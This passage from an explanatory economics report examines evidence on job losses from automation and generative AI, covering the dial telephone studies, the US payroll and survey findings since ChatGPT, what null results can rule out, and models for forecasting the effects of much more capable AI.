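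Job losses are more likely when a translation has costs other than wages. If wages are half the cost and the other half stays the same, the price falls by 10% instead of 20%. Even with the strongest response in the table, the agency then sells about 123 documents and needs 99 translators. If it keeps the saving as profit, sales do not rise and it needs 80 translators.

Customers also respond differently when one agency cuts its prices than when the whole industry does. A single agency can win customers from its rivals, so its sales might rise by 2% for each 1% price cut. If all agencies get the tool and cut their prices, they can grow only by selling more translations in total, so sales might rise by only 0.5% for each 1% cut. A randomised trial across agencies could then show that the tool creates jobs, even though 11% of translation jobs would disappear if the whole industry adopted it.

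### Spillovers and small shocks

Spillovers can distort natural experiments in the same way. After a city automated its exchange, its older operators became more likely to move away. If some took jobs in cities that still had manual exchanges, they may have left fewer openings for women there. Employment in these comparison cities would then have fallen too, hiding part of the loss from automation. This probably explains little of the result for young women, because the automated cities kept growing in population.

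A more serious difficulty for forecasting is that the shocks in these studies were small relative to the economy. The Finnish programme paid for about 0.7% of the country's investment in machinery and equipment. Dial telephones eliminated nearly 2% of young women's jobs in a city, which is a lot for a single technology but left the other 98% largely unaffected. Young women could become typists because the new switches did not automate typing. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that robots, software and AI could directly affect a larger share of employment, though they expect most of today's automation to happen more gradually.

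The same data include some cities where other employers did not make up for the lost jobs. In the cities hit hardest early in the Great Depression, young women's employment fell after the exchanges switched to machines. Losses also seem to have been greater in manufacturing cities, where most of the other jobs went to men. The machine's effect on employment therefore depended on whether other employers were hiring.

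## What do the job data since ChatGPT show, and what do null results rule out?

ChatGPT became available across the United States on the same day in November 2022, so researchers cannot compare cities that got it early with cities that got it late, as they can for dial telephones. Most compare occupations instead. If AI is eliminating jobs, employment in occupations whose work a chatbot can do should have started falling relative to employment in other occupations after late 2022.

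Several studies of this kind find that employment has weakened among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI. Studies of the whole workforce mostly find no clear change. Such a null result can mean that AI had little effect, or that the data were too imprecise to show an effect.

### What the exposure scores measure

Most of these studies use a score by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which starts from an official list of the tasks in each American occupation. The language model GPT-4 rated whether a system like itself could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. A task counts half if the system would need additional software to do this.

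Other scores use records of what people ask chatbots to do. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, describe one by Massenkoff and McCrory, two economists at the AI company Anthropic. It gives full weight to tasks people hand over to Anthropic's chatbot Claude, half weight to tasks they do with it, and no weight to the rest. If handed-over tasks take up 40% of an occupation's time and shared tasks 20%, the score is 0.5. The score is exactly zero for 379 occupations.

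Exposure measures based on usage records depend on who uses the chatbot. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) replaced one study's exposure measure with one based on consumers' use of Claude, which raised the share of American jobs in the most exposed group from about 16% to 30%. A later batch of Claude data raised it to 36%. A result that holds with only one measure may therefore reflect the choice of measure more than the effect of AI.

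### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most discussed evidence of job losses comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou's score.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. It was therefore 19% lower in the exposed occupations than if it had kept pace:

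1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19

Older workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed group and 6% overall, and the three economists found no evidence of widespread job losses.

The 19% loss is relative to employment in less exposed occupations. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed groups of occupations and 43 were in others. By June 2026 the exposed groups had fallen to about 51 and the others had risen to 47, so the total fell only from 100 to 98. If the four additional workers in other occupations would otherwise have taken exposed jobs, the 19% overstates the loss, because their move both lowers employment in the exposed occupations and raises it in the comparison group. But the 2% fall in the total may understate the loss, because employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% among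 people aged 35 to 40, and might have grown among the young too without AI.

Employers reduced the number of young people in exposed occupations by hiring fewer of them, not by dismissing more. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks to Claude. Each additional standard deviation of this use was associated with about 10% lower employment growth among people aged 22 to 25, and the association weakened steadily with age. Where people mostly work alongside Claude, young workers' employment did not fall in the same way. This difference between the two kinds of use is better evidence that AI played a part than the 19% gap, because most other explanations give no reason to expect it.

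ADP's client sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations, and it leaves out firms that closed. Tucker (2026), in *You’re (not) Hired*, used official employment records instead. These records contain industries but not occupations, so Tucker compared industries within states. In the most exposed fifth, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, again mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

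The hiring rate in Tucker's study had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because employment had shrunk. For example, an industry that employs 100 young people and hires 20 has a hiring rate of 20%. If it later employs 85 and hires 17, the rate is still 20%.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) compared firms that adopted generative AI with other firms, using CVs and job advertisements covering nearly 62 million American workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for an "AI integrator", someone to build generative AI into its operations. Starting in the first quarter of 2023, junior employment at adopters fell sharply relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. Slower hiring again explained most of the fall.

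The firms chose whether to adopt AI, so this study has the same selection problem as other studies of adopters. The early start is also a reason for caution, because few firms could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within four months. Some may have held back on hiring because they expected to need fewer juniors, but something else may already have been changing at these firms. Tucker's finding of an immediate fall in hiring raises the same doubt.

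### Interest rates, education and earlier trends

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Iscenko and Millet (2026), who found that job advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says he thinks junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT, which suggests to him that "it's something else".

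Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested several explanations by adding controls. The table gives the change in employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, at firms with payroll data since 2018.

| Control | Difference in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
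| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −19.5 to 1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to 3.2 |

Interest rates make almost no difference, but the measure of sensitivity to them comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms or banks. Tucker estimated that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the fall in young workers' employment, which would leave about 9 of the 12 percentage points.

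Education matters much more. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and pandemic school closures may have left recent graduates less prepared for work. Controlling for the share of graduates halves the gap, which is then no longer clearly different from zero. But the control may also remove part of AI's own effect, because chatbots are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the control as the two ends of a range. That range is hard to narrow with these data because none of the least exposed occupations has more than 35% graduates.

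Earlier trends are harder to dismiss. During the pandemic, young people's employment held up better in exposed occupations, many of which they could do from home. By mid-2020 it had risen about 13 percentage points relative to employment in the least exposed occupations. It had returned to its earlier relative level by November 2022, and fell another 17 points by June 2026.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a return to normal should have stopped at the old level, which is a good argument against attributing the whole decline to a post-pandemic correction. But the decline did not speed up when ChatGPT appeared. The first 13 points took just under two and a half years (more than 5 points a year), and the next 17 took just over three and a half (slightly less than 5 a year). The earlier cause might have continued, or AI might have become the cause just as the correction ended.

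Economists also disagree about how much remote work, which can make it harder for employers to train beginners, explains the link between AI exposure and employment. Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work considerably weakened the link. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors followed their method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found the link. They attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in the data.

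### How a general hiring slowdown affects the young

The comparison with older workers is meant to rule out causes that affect a whole occupation, but it does not rule out a general fall in hiring, which can affect young people in exposed occupations the most even without AI.

Suppose an accounting firm has 100 accountants aged 22 to 25, spread evenly across the four ages. Each year 25 of them turn 26, so the firm has to hire 25 more in that age range to stay at 100. If it cuts hiring by a fifth, to 20, the group shrinks to 95 although nobody has lost a job. If a warehouse cuts hiring by the same proportion, its 22-to-25 age group shrinks less at first, because many of its staff start at 18 and turn 22 while working there.

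American employers have been hiring and dismissing fewer people, a pattern that Rodgers and Kassens describe as a "low-hire, low-fire" economy in research reported by CIO Dive. They still attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among people aged 18 to 24 to growing demand for the skills required for AI jobs. Meng and Chen report that young workers in exposed jobs had similar relative declines during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, before generative AI existed.

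Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer part of this objection. They found a similar gap in occupations that do not require a degree and among people aged 18 to 21, where exposed and less exposed occupations depend more equally on new hires. A general hiring slowdown probably explains some of the gap, but it does not easily explain why the fall was largest where people hand tasks to AI.

National surveys also suggest a smaller gap than the payroll data. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations among the youngest workers was −13.2% in the ADP payroll sample. In the American Community Survey, a large official survey of households, it was −2.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.5% to 1.1%. This null result makes a national gap as large as 13% by 2024 very unlikely, but it does not rule out a gap of 5%.

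### Studies that find little change

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, regularly tests whether employment has changed more in occupations that use more AI. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the Lab's 14 October update found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment. The update also found no clear shift in the mix of occupations with the arrival of AI.

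SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, calculated that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI, similar to the 0.85-point rise among the least exposed. Massenkoff and McCrory also found no clear effect on unemployment using their exposure score.

Fairlie and Wu (2026) found in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change this conclusion. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment was higher where remote work was more common.

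Unemployment is a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs if AI mainly reduces hiring. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer of them moved straight into work from outside the labour force, and the unemployment rate doesn't count people outside the labour force.

People who become unemployed usually don't stay unemployed for long, which also hides job losses. Meng and Chen assume that 45% of unemployed people find work or stop looking each month. Under this and their other assumptions, only about 2.8% of the jobs lost since late 2022 would show up as unemployment in a typical month. If exposed occupations had lost 10% of their jobs, their unemployment rate would be less than 0.3 percentage points higher. Massenkoff and McCrory's study could detect a gap of roughly one percentage point. By the same calculation,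 a gap that large would appear only if the most exposed quarter of occupations had lost about 36% of their jobs.

### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

Exposure scores cannot show whether jobs disappeared at employers that used AI. Humlum and Vestergaard could check this in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* because they asked Danish workers whether their employers encouraged chatbot use and linked the answers to official records.

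They found the same fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations as in the United States. But the fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, even those that also provided training and their own chatbots. If AI caused the fall, it must also have reduced young people's employment at workplaces that didn't encourage chatbot use. For example, employers that had not adopted AI might have hired less because they expected to use it later.

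The Danish data also show how a simple comparison can mislead. Workers who used chatbots with their employers' encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to. The whole difference predated ChatGPT.

Humlum and Vestergaard argue that large spillovers are unlikely, because an employer that adopts AI affects its rivals only if its own employment or output changes. The 11 occupations they studied also kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours worked in Denmark. These are good reasons to doubt that chatbots had a large effect in Denmark by December 2024, when the data end. The result may not hold for 2025, because a later study by the Danish central bank found slower employment growth at small employers that adopted AI.

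### How many lost jobs could the null results hide?

Meng and Chen asked how large an effect would have gone undetected in the American data. They compared the employment estimates with a benchmark they call full conversion, in which employers turn all the working time AI saves into job cuts.

American workers aged 18 to 64 spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026. They reported that it saved them between 1.4% and 2.2% of their hours. Meng and Chen combined these figures with their own version of the Budget Lab's comparison, which covers early 2022 to early 2026 and uses the survey behind the US unemployment rate. In simplified form, the calculation has these steps:

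1. Over the dates of the comparison, each hour of AI use saved about 0.36 hours, or 22 minutes. With full conversion, employment would therefore fall by about 0.36% for each 1% of working time that people spend using AI.
2. Nobody measures AI use in every occupation, so Meng and Chen assume that it is proportional to the exposure score. Their figures then imply that people in the more exposed occupations spent about 13 percentage points more of their time using AI than people in the comparison group.
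3. Full conversion would lower employment in the exposed occupations by about 13 × 0.36, or 4.6%, relative to the others.
4. The estimate is that employment in the exposed occupations rose by 1.3% relative to the others. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 5.0% to a rise of 7.6%.

The interval includes a fall of 4.6%, so the data do not rule out full conversion. Meng and Chen express the same result per unit of AI time. The largest fall in the interval, divided by the difference in AI use, gives an upper bound on the response:

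5.0 / 12.8 ≈ 0.39

This is above the benchmark of 0.36. The bound would have to be below 0.36 to exclude full conversion.

If the full 2.2% of working time became lost jobs, the United States, where about 166 million people work, would have over 3.5 million fewer jobs. The null result is equally compatible with AI having created jobs in the exposed occupations. A forecaster can't use it to show that AI is harmless or that hidden losses exist.

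Two other comparisons also fail to exclude full conversion. One follows a design by Chandar, a co-author of the payroll study, and its upper bound of 0.45 is above the benchmark of 0.35. The other covers 686 occupations in a survey of employers between May 2022 and May 2025. With the same estimate, its standard error would have to be 51% to 64% smaller to exclude full conversion. The 133-country study discussed earlier could also easily have missed a substantial effect.

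### What the calculation assumes

The margin between 0.39 and 0.36 is narrow, and Meng and Chen chose the details of their calculation after they knew the employment results. They disclose this and list their changes. One version, which removes the trend from 2015 to 2019, at first seemed to exclude full conversion. It no longer did once they calculated the confidence interval with about two million simulations instead of 499, and the bound is now 0.38. The result is so close to the benchmark that which side it falls on doesn't matter much.

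The assumption about AI use matters more. If people in highly exposed occupations use AI less than their scores suggest, the two groups differ less in AI use and comparing them is less informative. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, AI hours rose with exposure only about 23% as fast as Meng and Chen assume, although this estimate is imprecise. If the same were true of detailed occupations, the difference in AI use would be about 3 percentage points instead of 13. Full conversion would then lower relative employment by only about 1%, which is far too small for this survey to detect.

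Meng and Chen also assume that a given amount of AI use has the same proportional effect in every occupation, that exposed occupations would have grown like the others without AI, and that effects in one occupation don't spill over into another.

AI could also have a larger effect than full conversion would imply. The survey asks workers how much time they spend using AI, so it can miss work that software does without them. If a company replaces its whole customer service team with an AI system, the former staff report no time saved. Workers may also misjudge how much time they save.

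By the same reasoning, the Danish null result does not rule out that working hours fell by the full amount of time chatbots saved. Chatbot users in Denmark reported saving about 3% of their time, and the share of workers using chatbots was about 35 percentage points higher at workplaces that encouraged it. These workplaces therefore saved only about 1% more of their total working time than the others. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out average effects on hours larger than 2%, so they could have missed a 1% drop.

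Meng and Chen's data on young workers are more informative. They calculate that if all the job losses fell on young workers, employers could have converted at most about 35% of the saved time into job cuts. This calculation would not detect losses spread evenly across ages, because they would not change young workers' share of employment.

### The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research organisation, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributed the gap to employers hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs, and named AI as a possible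 cause.

The fall of 700,000 is a change in the actual number of jobs, while the 1.5 million also depends on how many jobs there would have been if the earlier trend had continued. Small differences in that trend have a large effect over several years. If there were 50 million white-collar jobs at the end of 2019, growth of 1% a year would bring the total to 53.6 million seven years later, and growth of 0.6% would bring it to 52.1 million. Lowering the assumed growth rate by 0.4 percentage points would therefore remove a gap of 1.5 million.

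White-collar employment could have grown more slowly for several reasons. The years before the pandemic were a long recovery from the financial crisis, and such growth rarely lasts. Many firms hired heavily in 2021 and 2022 and then needed fewer new staff. Interest rates rose, and a tax change in 2022 stopped companies from immediately deducting the full cost of developing software. The population aged, and immigration fell sharply. Other jobs grew, so a general recession is an unlikely explanation, but that growth does not distinguish AI from other causes that mainly affect office jobs.

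The trend could also make AI's effect look too small. Spending on AI has created work for engineers, lawyers and salespeople, and the gap might have been larger without that spending.

The missing jobs are consistent with the null results. If exposed occupations contain about a third of American jobs, or 55 million, and all 1.5 million missing jobs are from those occupations, employment in them would be about 2.7% lower than otherwise. Meng and Chen's confidence interval for these occupations runs from −5.0% to 7.6%, so they could not have distinguished a loss of that size from no loss.

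## Which research designs can inform forecasts about much more capable AI?

A forecaster who wants to use a study of automation needs to know whether it measured a past effect correctly and whether a different technology would have a similar effect. The estimate that each American robot displaced about six local workers could be right for robots between 1990 and 2007 but wrong for software that does most office work. A correlation between countries usually doesn't provide a reliable estimate of even the past effect.

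Whether a past effect would recur with much more capable AI depends on what caused it. Young women found other jobs after telephone exchanges switched to dialling partly because the new switches could not do other work, such as typing letters or serving lunch. The result may apply to other machines that can do only a few kinds of work, but not to a technology that can also do the jobs displaced workers would move into. It is therefore more reliable to take narrower estimates from past studies, such as how long displaced people take to find work or how much more customers buy when prices fall, and use them to calculate the total effect anew.

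### Fewer tasks left for people

AI that could do most tasks would displace far more people than dialling did, and leave them fewer jobs to move to.

The labour-pay identity, in which workers' total pay equals their share of output times output, shows how fast the problem grows. Suppose that people do all tasks and receive all output, and that AI then takes over a share a of the tasks. Workers keep a share 1 − a of the tasks, and their share of output is the same. To keep their total pay constant, output must grow by:

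required growth = 1/(1 − a) − 1

If a is 5%, output must grow by 5.3%, which takes about two years at a growth rate of 2.5% a year. If a is 50%, output must double, which takes 28 years. If a is 95%, output must reach twenty times its old level, which takes about 120 years.

When AI automates the first 5% of tasks, output has to rise by about 1.05% per percentage point to keep employment constant. Applying that rate to 95% of tasks would suggest that output has to double, but it actually has to rise by 1,900%. The step from 90% to 95% alone raises the required output from ten to twenty times its original level.

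The formula gives the output that workers need, not the output that AI would produce. For that, a forecaster needs a model of production. In a very simple one, buyers spend equally on every task, a machine is as productive as a person, everyone works, and there are k machines per worker. The wage, relative to an economy without machines, is then:

wage = (k(1 − a)/a)^a

The table shows the results with nine machines per worker. All figures are multiples of their level without machines.

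| Share of tasks automated | Output needed to keep total pay constant | Output in the model | Wage in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.36 | 1.29 |
| 30% | 1.43 | 3.56 | 2.49 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| 70% | 3.33 | 8.58 | 2.57 |
| 90% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 1.00 |

In the model, wages rise at first because machines add so much output, then fall as workers compete for the few tasks that remain. A researcher with data only from 5% to 30% automation would find that automation raises wages and, by extending the line, would predict a wage of about 5.4 at 90%. The model's wage at 90% is 1.0. Machines then cost as much as people, so firms have no reason to automate further. With ten times as many machines, the wage at 90% would be about 8, so the outcome depends on investment as well as on what AI can do.

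Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, found the same hump shape in a much richer model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the work people do. They rank tasks by how much computation each requires and assume that machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises over time. If there is no limit to how much computation a task can require, some tasks always remain for people. If the human brain's limited computing power sets a maximum, machines eventually do every task.

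Workers' share of output can differ from their share of tasks. If a hospital automates everything except nursing and patients still insist on nurses, nurses may receive a large part of its spending. The formula then overstates the required growth. Wages can also rise while labour's share falls, as in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), where AI raises output faster than it raises the wage.

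But an average wage can hide large losses. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models workers who compete with AI separately from those whose work complements it. The price of AI limits what the first group can earn, so their wages fall as AI improves, even while total output rises. Their wages fall regardless of how many of them lose their jobs, so a study that counts only jobs could miss most of the harm.

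### Adoption that outruns retraining

The number of people between jobs is roughly the number displaced each year multiplied by the years they take to find new work. If a technology displaces 1% of the workforce a year and each person needs nine months, about 0.75% of the workforce is between jobs. If it displaces 7% a year, the figure is over 5% even if people still need only nine months, and they would probably need longer because so many would be competing for the same courses and vacancies. Studies of slow technologies cannot show how much longer.

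Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, examines this problem with a model that keeps the total amount of automation fixed and changes only its speed. It works as follows:

1. AI eventually automates 35% of labour tasks, and employers have already made a tenth of that change. Going from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption takes 14.6 years on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast one.
2. Displaced workers retrain. Without a queue this takes nine or ten months on average, a figure based on US training records. But the system can return at most 2.6% of the workforce to work each year. That equals the highest rate of displacement on the slow path. On the fast path, displacement peaks at 8.75% a year.
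3. As the queue grows, retraining becomes less attractive compared with early retirement or disability benefits, and more people leave the labour force for good.

AI displaces 31.5% of the workforce and ends up doing the same work on both paths, but 8.0% of displaced workers leave the labour force on the slow path, compared with 26.0% on the fast path. The fast path therefore raises the loss from about 2.5% of the workforce to about 8.2%.

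The 8.0% is an assumption that Levy Yeyati chose to match a January 2024 survey of 1,425 displaced American workers, so only the increase comes from the model.

Faster adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that the fast path produces more output overall only if the rest of the transition raises labour productivity by at least 12.0%. Counting the value of free time to people who stop working lowers the threshold to 7.2%. Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with two scenarios based on OECD estimates, in which productivity rises by 4.1% or 9.4%. At this retraining capacity, the 9.4% rise meets only the lower threshold, and the 4.1% rise meets neither.

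A person displaced at the peak of the slow path also delays others in the queue. Those delays cost 1.29 years of average earnings, slightly more than the 1.22 years that the person's own move costs. An employer deciding when to automate has no reason to consider the cost to others in the queue. Comparing firms would not measure this cost either, because people from adopting and non-adopting firms wait in the same queue.

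Nobody has measured the capacity of this system, so Levy Yeyati tries several values. Halving the capacity raises the share leaving the labour force from 24.4% to 45.3%. A US federal programme trained only 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, while 2.6% of American workers is more than 4 million people. Most displaced workers, however, find new jobs without formal training. If AI automates 45% of tasks instead of 35%, the 7.2% threshold rises to 9.9%.

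The model also assumes that people who retrain can find jobs in other activities, at somewhat lower wages if many arrive at once. This assumption is plausible when AI automates a third of tasks but much harder to defend if AI could do nearly all of them, so the model probably understates how hard it would be to find other work in that case.

### Disappearing comparison groups

Comparing users of a technology with non-users becomes hard once nearly everyone uses it. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke 2026) reports that 12% of workers in 35 European countries used generative AI for their jobs in 2024, with national shares ranging from under 3% to about a quarter. In the United States, the share rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026.

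Suppose that AI lowers employment by 10% at every firm that adopts it. In one region, firms with 10% of the jobs have adopted it, and in another region of the same size, firms with 40% have. Employment is 3 percentage points lower in the second region, and the two together have lost 2.5% of their jobs. A few years later, the shares are 90% and 95%. The gap between the regions is now only half a point, but the total loss has grown to 9.25%. Comparing the regions is now almost useless for estimating that loss. The firms that still do without AI are also likely to be unusual, so they show little about how employment at the other firms would have changed without it.

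A study can also come too early to detect an effect. Henseke compared workers in similar occupations across countries with different levels of adoption, and found no clear effect of AI on which tasks they did. But most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, when few employers had had time to reorganise. Researchers studying robots had decades after the first installations in which they could compare adopters with non-adopters. They may have only a few years to do this for AI, after which they would have to compare heavy users with light users, or the months before and after a more capable system appears.

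Results may also fail to carry over from one country to another. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge whether existing technology could feasibly take over each of 18,797 tasks in each of 124 economies. For low-income countries, 43.2% of the judgements changed from exposed to not exposed when the model considered local conditions instead of American ones, compared with 6.7% for high-income countries. A clinic that keeps its records on paper, for example, cannot easily automate record-keeping, even if that task is rated as exposed under American conditions.

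A language model's judgements could be wrong, so Garg and colleagues tested them on countries they had left out when fitting their predictions. Adding the local scores improved predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of 23 European countries. Forecasters could test estimates over time in the same way. If an estimate based on the chatbots of 2023 does not predict what happened when firms adopted AI agents, there is little reason to trust it for later systems.

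### What each design can contribute

The last row of the table refers to structural models, which are sets of equations for how firms, workers and customers respond to one another. Acemoglu and Restrepo used such a model to turn their local estimate for robots into a national estimate.

| Design | What it identifies | Spillovers it misses | What it can contribute to a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
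| Country correlation | Whether automation and employment vary together, not why | Jobs gained or lost in other countries | A rough check against enormous past effects |
| Country-industry panel | The relative effect on industries that automate more | Jobs created or lost in the rest of the economy | Responses of prices, output and skills |
| Local areas | The relative effect on exposed areas, including local shops | Gains and losses shared by the whole country | How many people leave the labour force, and for how long |
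| Firms | The relative effect on adopters | Losses at rivals, unless measured separately, and jobs that people find elsewhere | Adoption speeds and changes in hiring |
| Occupations | The relative change in exposed jobs | Moves into the comparison occupations and effects on all occupations | Early signs of who is losing work |
| Natural experiments and trials | The effect of one technology on those it reached | Most effects on the wider economy | The most reliable figures for time saved and for adjustment |
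| Structural models | What follows from the assumptions, for the whole economy | Whatever the equations leave out | Scenarios outside past experience |

Structural models are the only design that can describe an economy unlike any researchers have observed. They are also the easiest to get wrong, because no data exist from such an economy to test them. In Huang's model of AI, for example, the same local job losses led to a national loss or gain depending on how much money AI saves.

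### Combining the designs

A forecaster can use the other designs to supply a model with numbers, and then change the assumptions about AI. Take a single occupation in which wages are the only cost and employers pass all savings on to customers. If AI saves a share s of the time on the work where employers use it, and they use it for a share u of the work, then:

jobs = (1 − s × u)^(1 − e)

Here jobs are measured as a multiple of their original number, and e is the percentage by which sales rise for each 1% cut in price. Trials can provide s, surveys and company records can provide u, and studies of prices and sales can provide e.

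Suppose current AI saves 20% of the time on 40% of the work, while a much more capable system saves 80% of the time on 90% of the work.

| Response of sales (e) | Current AI | Much more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% fewer jobs | 47% fewer jobs |
| 1.5 | 4% more jobs | 89% more jobs |

With current AI, the two cases differ by about 8 percentage points, which many existing studies could not detect, so a null result today is compatible with both. With the more capable system, the occupation loses almost half its jobs in one case and nearly doubles in size in the other.

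How strongly sales respond to price can also change as prices fall. People might buy many more translations when the price halves, but few more if it falls further. If e is 1.5 until the price has halved and 0.5 afterwards, the more capable system creates 6% more jobs instead of 89%.

A forecaster modelling a whole economy also has to estimate where displaced workers go. The telephone operators' later careers, or the rate at which people left the labour force in areas with many robots, can provide starting values for a model like Levy Yeyati's. These values should be worse in scenarios where many people lose their jobs at once.

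Forecasts need separate scenarios for AI's capability and its adoption, because employers may take years to use what AI can already do. The timing may also depend on the state of the economy. In October, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Joseph Briggs of the investment bank Goldman Sachs had found that companies tend to save automation layoffs for downturns. If so, a forecaster should run each scenario with and without a recession. In November, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Goldman expected the "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year. An absence of layoffs during that year would be weak evidence about the total number of jobs lost to AI.

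### From modest gains to full automation

Published projections differ enormously, mostly because they assume different amounts of automation. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, or roughly 0.7% over a decade, and will widen the gap between capital and labour income. Acemoglu considers most of the exposed tasks either low in value or not yet reliably automatable.

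*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses a similar calculation with newer figures. It multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI by the productivity gain on those tasks and by labour's share of costs:

19.9% × 175.1% × 57% ≈ 20%

The result is almost thirty times Acemoglu's. The study projects the gain of 175.1% from experiments with successive AI models and assumes that automating all exposed tasks is profitable.

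However, the multiplication is accurate only for small changes. A 5% rise in productivity saves nearly 5% of labour costs, but a 175.1% rise saves only about 64%, since no technology can save more than all the labour. With 64%, the calculation gives about 7%, which is still ten times Acemoglu's figure. The study also assumes that the economy's mix of tasks stays the same, which is unlikely over a decade of such rapid change.

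*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises scenarios from Korinek and Suh's models of near-full automation. In one, automation continues at its historical pace and never covers all tasks. In another, machines can do every task within 20 years, and in a third, within 5. Wages may fall if automation is too fast, even if it never covers all tasks.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares projections of economic growth from AI. At the low end, based on Acemoglu's work, AI adds about 0.12 percentage points a year to growth. At the high end, output grows by 18% or 30% a year. If AI does 95% of tasks, output must grow twentyfold to keep workers' pay constant, which would take 18 years at 18% growth. But if AI does every task and workers' share of output falls to zero, no amount of growth can keep their pay constant. They would then depend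 on owning capital or on redistribution.

The sceptical and dramatic projections rely on similar economics and differ mainly over how many tasks AI will be able to do and how soon. Evidence about robots cannot settle which is right about that. It can help predict what happens once AI can do those tasks, on which experts also disagree.

### What economists and AI researchers expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records, and 401 members of the public. They asked respondents for overall forecasts and for forecasts under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do.

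The economists gave rapid AI progress a probability of 14%, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%. They expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 61.0% in 2030 and 58.3% in 2050. If progress is rapid, they expected the share to be 55.0% in 2050, about 4 points lower than if it is slow. Karger and colleagues put that difference at around 10 million jobs, which would leave out anyone who lost a job and was still looking for another.

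These medians don't show how uncertain the economists were. For 2050 under rapid progress, their combined forecasts of the share of people in the labour force ran from about 45% to 65%, with roughly a one-in-seven chance of a figure below 45%. The AI experts expected faster economic growth than the economists in that scenario (5.3% a year against 3.5%) but nearly the same labour force share, 54%.

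People disagreed about the long-run effects mainly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they expected it at different times. Better evidence on hiring, prices and retraining could therefore narrow the disagreement, even if nobody can predict the technology.

Many economists expected modest growth because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. That comparison may be too reassuring, because AI reached in two years a level of use that took the internet around five, according to *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025). But using a tool is easier than reorganising a company around it, so large effects could still take a long time to appear. The survey closed in February 2026, so its probabilities reflect the AI systems available then.

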